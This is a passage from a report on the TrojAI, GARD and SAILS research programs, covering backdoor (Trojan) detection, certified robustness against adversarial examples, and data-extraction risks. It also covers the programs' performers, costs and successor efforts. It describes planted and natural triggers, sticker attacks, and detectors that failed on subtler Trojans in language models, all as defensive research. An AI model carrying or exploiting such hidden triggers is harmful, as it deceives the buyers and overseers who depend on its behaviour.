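The test team then searched directly for accidental triggers. Using the sign classifiers from September 2022, it optimized patches covering 5% to 15% of a sign. In Trojaned models, the team sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger this way. After excluding those cases, it found that clean and Trojaned models were about equally vulnerable. It reported no accidental patch of this size that worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers almost always worked. The team concluded that natural flaws had not distorted the program's scores.

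This supports the office's distinction as a rule for running an experiment, though an accidental patch that works half the time is still dangerous.

A natural Trojan can also be an ordinary feature of the world. Reese and colleagues imagine a model that classifies buildings in aerial photographs and has learned to associate soccer fields with schools. A military that discovered this could build a soccer field on its base so that the model would mistake the base for a school. To look for such shortcuts, the test team trained a model on more than a million satellite images and checked whether its errors depended on factors that should be irrelevant. Its error rate on military facilities was significantly different in images taken between 8 and 9 a.m. The team calls this work exploratory and had not yet tested whether such weaknesses cause detectors to raise false alarms.

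The Purdue team's Ex-Ray is a method for separating natural triggers from planted ones without knowing a model's history. It first identifies which internal features distinguish, say, stop signs from speed limit signs. If a suspicious patch changes mostly those features, Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as natural, and otherwise as planted. It improved the accuracy of existing scanners by 2% to 41%. A buyer might still want to know about the natural triggers it dismisses.

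### What GARD's guarantees cover

DARPA wanted GARD to end the arms race between attacks and defenses. One way to do that is to prove that no attack of a certain kind can succeed. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021), a paper on reducing a model's errors on the cases it handles worst, acknowledges a GARD agreement titled "Provably Robust Deep Learning".

Two other papers that credit GARD build on randomized smoothing, which works as follows:

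1. The software makes many copies of an image and adds different random noise to each.
2. The model classifies every copy, and the most common answer wins.
3. If the winner's share is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no sufficiently small change to the original image can alter the result.

With normally distributed noise, the guaranteed distance is:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound on the winner's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Each color value in the image runs from 0 to 1, and distance is the square root of the summed squared changes in those values. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, R is about 1.16. That covers faint static over a whole image, but not turning a single pixel from black to white, which is a distance of 1.73, or putting a sticker on a sign, which is a larger change still.

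*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends the guarantee from the model's answer to its confidence. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) adds the noise inside the network instead of to the image. The network's orthogonal layers preserve distances, so a guarantee that holds inside the network also holds for the input.

Guarantees against stickers need a different measure, such as the number of changed pixels. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023), which may not have been GARD research, covers adversarial examples, poisoning and backdoors together. Its method gives each of many small models its own set of pixel positions and combines their predictions by vote. Changing one position can flip only one vote, even if the attacker changes it in every training image, so an answer that leads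 by more than 50 votes survives changes to any 25 positions. On a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs, the method could guarantee 41% of its predictions against changes at 25 positions, or 1.25 million altered pixels across all the images. The paper also shows that narrower guarantees can be fragile. One defense built for patches had a guaranteed accuracy that ranged from 0% to 72.7% against 24-pixel patches, depending only on their shape.

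These papers are a small part of GARD's output, and they do not show how well its unproven defenses withstood adaptive attacks. Meanwhile, attacks have continued to improve. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), which DARPA partly funded, describes physical attacks that people would not notice, unlike the conspicuous stickers of earlier work.

Adversarial examples remain an open problem. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) states its thesis in its title, and the single-pixel example shows one reason to agree, since attackers can make changes that a theorem doesn't cover. Researchers are now pursuing guarantees for language models too. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) deals with guardrail classifiers, which screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

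### The privacy problem SAILS was meant to solve

The attacks that SAILS was meant to defend against have developed unevenly. Membership inference has proved difficult on large language models. The 2024 paper *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* found that existing attacks mostly did little better than guessing. These models are typically trained on each text only once or a few times, so a single text has little effect on them. Many texts also closely resemble others outside the training data, which makes it less clear what counts as a member.

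That is only limited reassurance, because a model can still memorize and reproduce particular passages. TrojAI produced some evidence of this. SRI tried its memorization score on a public benchmark for extracting training data from language models, where the task is to decide which of a model's outputs are real training text. The score gave slightly better precision and recall than existing methods. An attacker can therefore use the measurement that helps buyers find Trojans to help recognize leaked data.

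## Who did the work, what did it cost, and what followed?

Universities did most of TrojAI's research, and government laboratories and their close partners tested it. GARD drew on similar organizations. Carnegie Mellon University and Johns Hopkins University worked on both programs, but apparently through different research groups.

### The performers and evaluators

Bold type marks the institutions that appear in both programs.

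| | TrojAI | GARD (partial list) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies and institutes | Arm; International Computer Science Institute; Peraton Labs; SRI International | Intel; IBM; Google Research (perhaps as an unpaid partner) |
| Universities | UC San Diego; University of Maryland, Baltimore County; Purdue; Indiana University Bloomington; University of Massachusetts; Boston University; Stony Brook | **Carnegie Mellon**; **Johns Hopkins**; Georgia Tech; University of Maryland; University of Chicago |
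| Testing | NIST; **Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory**; **Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute**; Sandia National Laboratories | Two Six Technologies; MITRE |
| Program managers | Jeff Alstott at the start, Kristopher Reese at the end | Hava Siegelmann, Bruce Draper, Alvaro Velasquez |

The TrojAI column is based on the author list of the final report by Reese and colleagues, so it may omit teams that left early. The GARD column comes from scattered announcements and acknowledgments and is certainly incomplete. SAILS has no column because no record of awards was found.

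Four organizations led TrojAI's final teams: the chip designer Arm, the defense contractor subsidiary Peraton Labs (formerly Perspecta Labs), and two nonprofit research institutes, the International Computer Science Institute and SRI International. SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* mistakenly calls SRI "Strategic Resources Inc." Of the 33 performers on the author list, 26 were at universities. The Purdue group, whose detectors had the best scores in many rounds, apparently worked under Peraton, as did the Indiana and Massachusetts researchers.

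The list also has 36 evaluators, slightly more than the number of performers. That count probably overstates testing's share of the program, because the evaluators wrote by far the longest chapter, an analysis of more than 200 pages, and were still working after the performers finished in December, apparently 2024. Even so, testing must have been a large part of the effort.

The bidding rules help explain who did which job. Sandia and the Software Engineering Institute are federally funded research and development centers, which outside organizations run for the government. The U.S. Army Research Office let such centers bid for TrojAI's research only if they showed that the private sector couldn't do it.

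The office wanted the winning bidders to work as one team. It planned to share contact details and concept papers, without the budgets, among the bidders it invited to submit full proposals, in case some wanted to bid together. The winners would hold weekly calls and share a Slack workspace, and IARPA intended to publish the records after the program. The public leaderboard then introduced some rivalry, and Reese and colleagues describe the rounds as competitive.

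In GARD, Intel was the prime contractor for a team that included Georgia Tech. The University of Maryland also had an award, and its researchers co-wrote both randomized smoothing papers that credit the program. Two Six Technologies built Armory, the program's testbed. DARPA credits the tools it released in December 2021 to researchers from Two Six, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research. Google may have taken part without GARD money. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, distinguishes Google's researchers from the teams DARPA was funding.

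The evidence for Carnegie Mellon's part in GARD is *Boosted CVaR Classification*, a paper by researchers at the university that acknowledges a GARD agreement. The university also runs the Software Engineering Institute, which helped test TrojAI's detectors, but none of the institute's staff on the TrojAI author list co-wrote the GARD paper. Johns Hopkins researchers acknowledge a GARD award in several papers, including Lo and Patel's work on adversarial videos. The university's Applied Physics Laboratory also tested TrojAI's detectors, but neither Lo nor Patel is on the TrojAI author list.

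GARD made an award to the University of Maryland, College Park, while TrojAI had researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, a separate university in the same state system. No research group is known to have worked on both programs, though a fuller list of GARD's research groups might include one.

GARD had at least three managers in about five years. Siegelmann ran the program when DARPA announced it. DOT&E's *GARD* (2022), a summary from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, lists Draper as project lead. ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024) names Velasquez as the manager by the spring of 2024, though it wrongly dates GARD's announcement to January 2022.

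### What the programs cost

IARPA has not published TrojAI's total cost, the size of the awards or the cost of the testing. IARPA's overall budget is also secret, because the US government releases only a single figure for national intelligence spending.

The best public clue to the program's cost is the staffing that the Army Research Office planned in 2019. Across all awardees, the program would support 8 to 10 senior researchers at a fifth of their time (about two full-time positions), and 16 to 20 graduate students and postdocs each year. The budget would also have to cover computing, travel and overhead.

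If a student or postdoc costs $100,000 to $150,000 a year and a full-time senior researcher $300,000 to $400,000, including overhead, the staff would cost roughly $2 million to $4 million a year. This is a guess, and it covers only the original two-year plan. It excludes the cost of building and running the tests, and of IARPA's later extension of the program to new kinds of AI and to removing Trojans.

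An outsider would have to look in several places to find the total cost. An Army contracting office handled the research awards, the Software Engineering Institute worked under a standing contract with the Department of Defense, and NIST is part of the Department of Commerce.

GARD's funding is easier to trace because DARPA publishes budget requests for individual programs. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for fiscal 2025, when the program was ending. The University of Maryland's award was $3.1 million. Intel described its project only as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort.

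If Maryland's award covered the planned 48 months, it came to about $775,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million a year would pay for about 13 such teams, or fewer once DARPA had paid for the testbed and the evaluation. A budget of around that size is therefore plausible for the earlier years too, although spending in a program's last year can be unusually low.

GARD does not appear in DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), which came out a month after the program was announced and covers one of the agency's research accounts. The exhibit lists the AI programs in that account, so GARD's money probably came from another one. It does give DARPA's fiscal 2020 requests for comparable programs: $26.1 million for Explainable AI, which sought models that can give reasons for their conclusions, and $25.6 million for Assured Autonomy, which sought safety guarantees for autonomous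 systems that learn. GARD's final-year request was less than half of either amount.

GARD was also a small part of DARPA's spending on AI. According to DefenseScoop, the agency had put more than $2 billion into AI through its AI Next campaign since 2018. Four years of GARD at $10 million a year would be about 2% of that.

### Where GARD's tools went

In the spring of 2024, Turek said that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools and capabilities to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon set up in 2022 to speed up its adoption of AI. DARPA mostly does early research and needs another organization to turn the results into something the military can use. The CDAO was an obvious choice because it serves the whole department. Turek expected it to adapt the open-source tools to military needs, such as recognizing a tank even when it has a sticker on it that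 causes a model to classify it as a school bus.

Turek did not name the tools or any military system that uses them. One sign of use outside DARPA is HEART, an IBM software library that extends the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for the CDAO's AI testing program. But the toolbox is older than GARD, so the CDAO might have adopted it without GARD. The Pentagon's operational test office posted its summary of GARD in May 2022, but that does not show that its testers used the tools.

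DARPA published GARD's tools, so anyone can use them without telling the agency. This makes GARD's influence hard to measure, and means it doesn't depend entirely on the Pentagon.

### TrojAI's impact, according to its manager and its final report

Kristopher Reese, TrojAI's last program manager, told SIGNAL Media that the program had had "a massive scientific impact". Reese's main evidence was that the performers and evaluators had produced slightly more than 150 publications. That is a lot for a program of this size, but it is little evidence of who used the work.

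Reese also said that TrojAI's data had become something of a standard for research on poisoning attacks, and cited a presentation at Black Hat, a security conference, by researchers from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain who had no part in TrojAI. According to Reese, they used its data to develop a kind of firewall for models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error). This would be the kind of outside use IARPA hoped for when it made the data public, but it is a single example from the program's own manager.

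In the final report, Reese and colleagues write that they engaged the research community less than they had hoped, but that the data sets helped researchers around the world develop new methods.

One piece of work, the TrojAI evaluators' FEUD method, did get an outside test, in a 2024 competition on making reconstructed triggers recognizable to people. The organizers planted 16 Trojans in an image classifier and showed the competitors' reconstructions to 100 people, who had to pick the true trigger from eight options. FEUD had the second-highest average recognition rate. People recognized its reconstruction of the clownfish trigger 92% of the time but its apple only 3% of the time, so a buyer could not rely on FEUD to identify any given trigger.

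Reese hoped that TrojAI would eventually lead to a commercial antivirus product for AI models, and thought that some of the teams might start companies. Reese also hoped that an organization like Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of electrical goods, would test models before the government buys them. The final report likewise recommends that organizations have a dedicated "AI Red Team" or a certification body test models before using them in critical systems. A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses.

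TrojAI's results show that such a certifier could run several detectors on a model and reject it if they detected a Trojan. It could not certify that a large language model is free of Trojans, because the detectors failed on the subtler ones. It would also often lack suitable reference models. Reese and colleagues report that most performers adapted their methods to work with little data, but still list this as an area that needs research.

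The rest of the advice is mostly about things that TrojAI left out. Reese and colleagues tell organizations to:

- choose their training data carefully and check where their models came from
- filter inputs and outputs while a model is running, and watch for unusual behavior
- look for misconfigured cloud platforms and for data sets with names that imitate trusted ones
- guard against insiders, who can poison data or steal a model's weights more easily than outsiders can.

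TrojAI assumed from the start that it was impractical for one organization to vet everything it uses, and Reese and colleagues still think so. But they conclude that no single safeguard is enough, so buyers need to vet as much as they can and use a detector as an additional safeguard. This is good advice, given the detectors' scores on language models.

Reese and colleagues also draw lessons for similar programs in the final report. They think hiding the test models was essential, but it took a lot of software engineering, and good test models became harder to produce as the models grew.

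Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI feels as if it is "ending too soon". The program never covered advanced reasoning models or language-model agents, which act on their own over many steps. A Trojan in an agent could cause harmful actions as well as wrong answers.

### The programs that came next

Reese and colleagues expect other DARPA and IARPA programs to continue the work but don't name any. The clearest successor to GARD is SABER, which DARPA announced in March 2025 in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. DARPA wants SABER to build a red team that can attack AI-enabled battlefield systems and assess how well they hold up in operation.

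SABER's use of a red team addresses a weakness in GARD's tests, which relied on published attacks, mostly on models in software. On a battlefield, the model is one part of a larger system, and the opponent may have unpublished attacks. A red team can look for the easiest way to make the whole system fail. But its findings are harder to turn into a score, and the military has good reason to keep them secret, so outside researchers may learn less from SABER than they did from GARD.

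*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) called for a DARPA-led program on interpretability (understanding how models work inside), control and adversarial robustness. Robustness was GARD's subject, and interpretability could help with Trojans because a buyer who understood a model's workings could look for hidden behavior directly. DARPA's AI Forge (2026) grew out of the plan.

The plan also asked the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, IARPA's parent, to publish an AI assurance standard for the intelligence agencies. A certification body like the one Reese and colleagues recommend would need such a standard to test models against.
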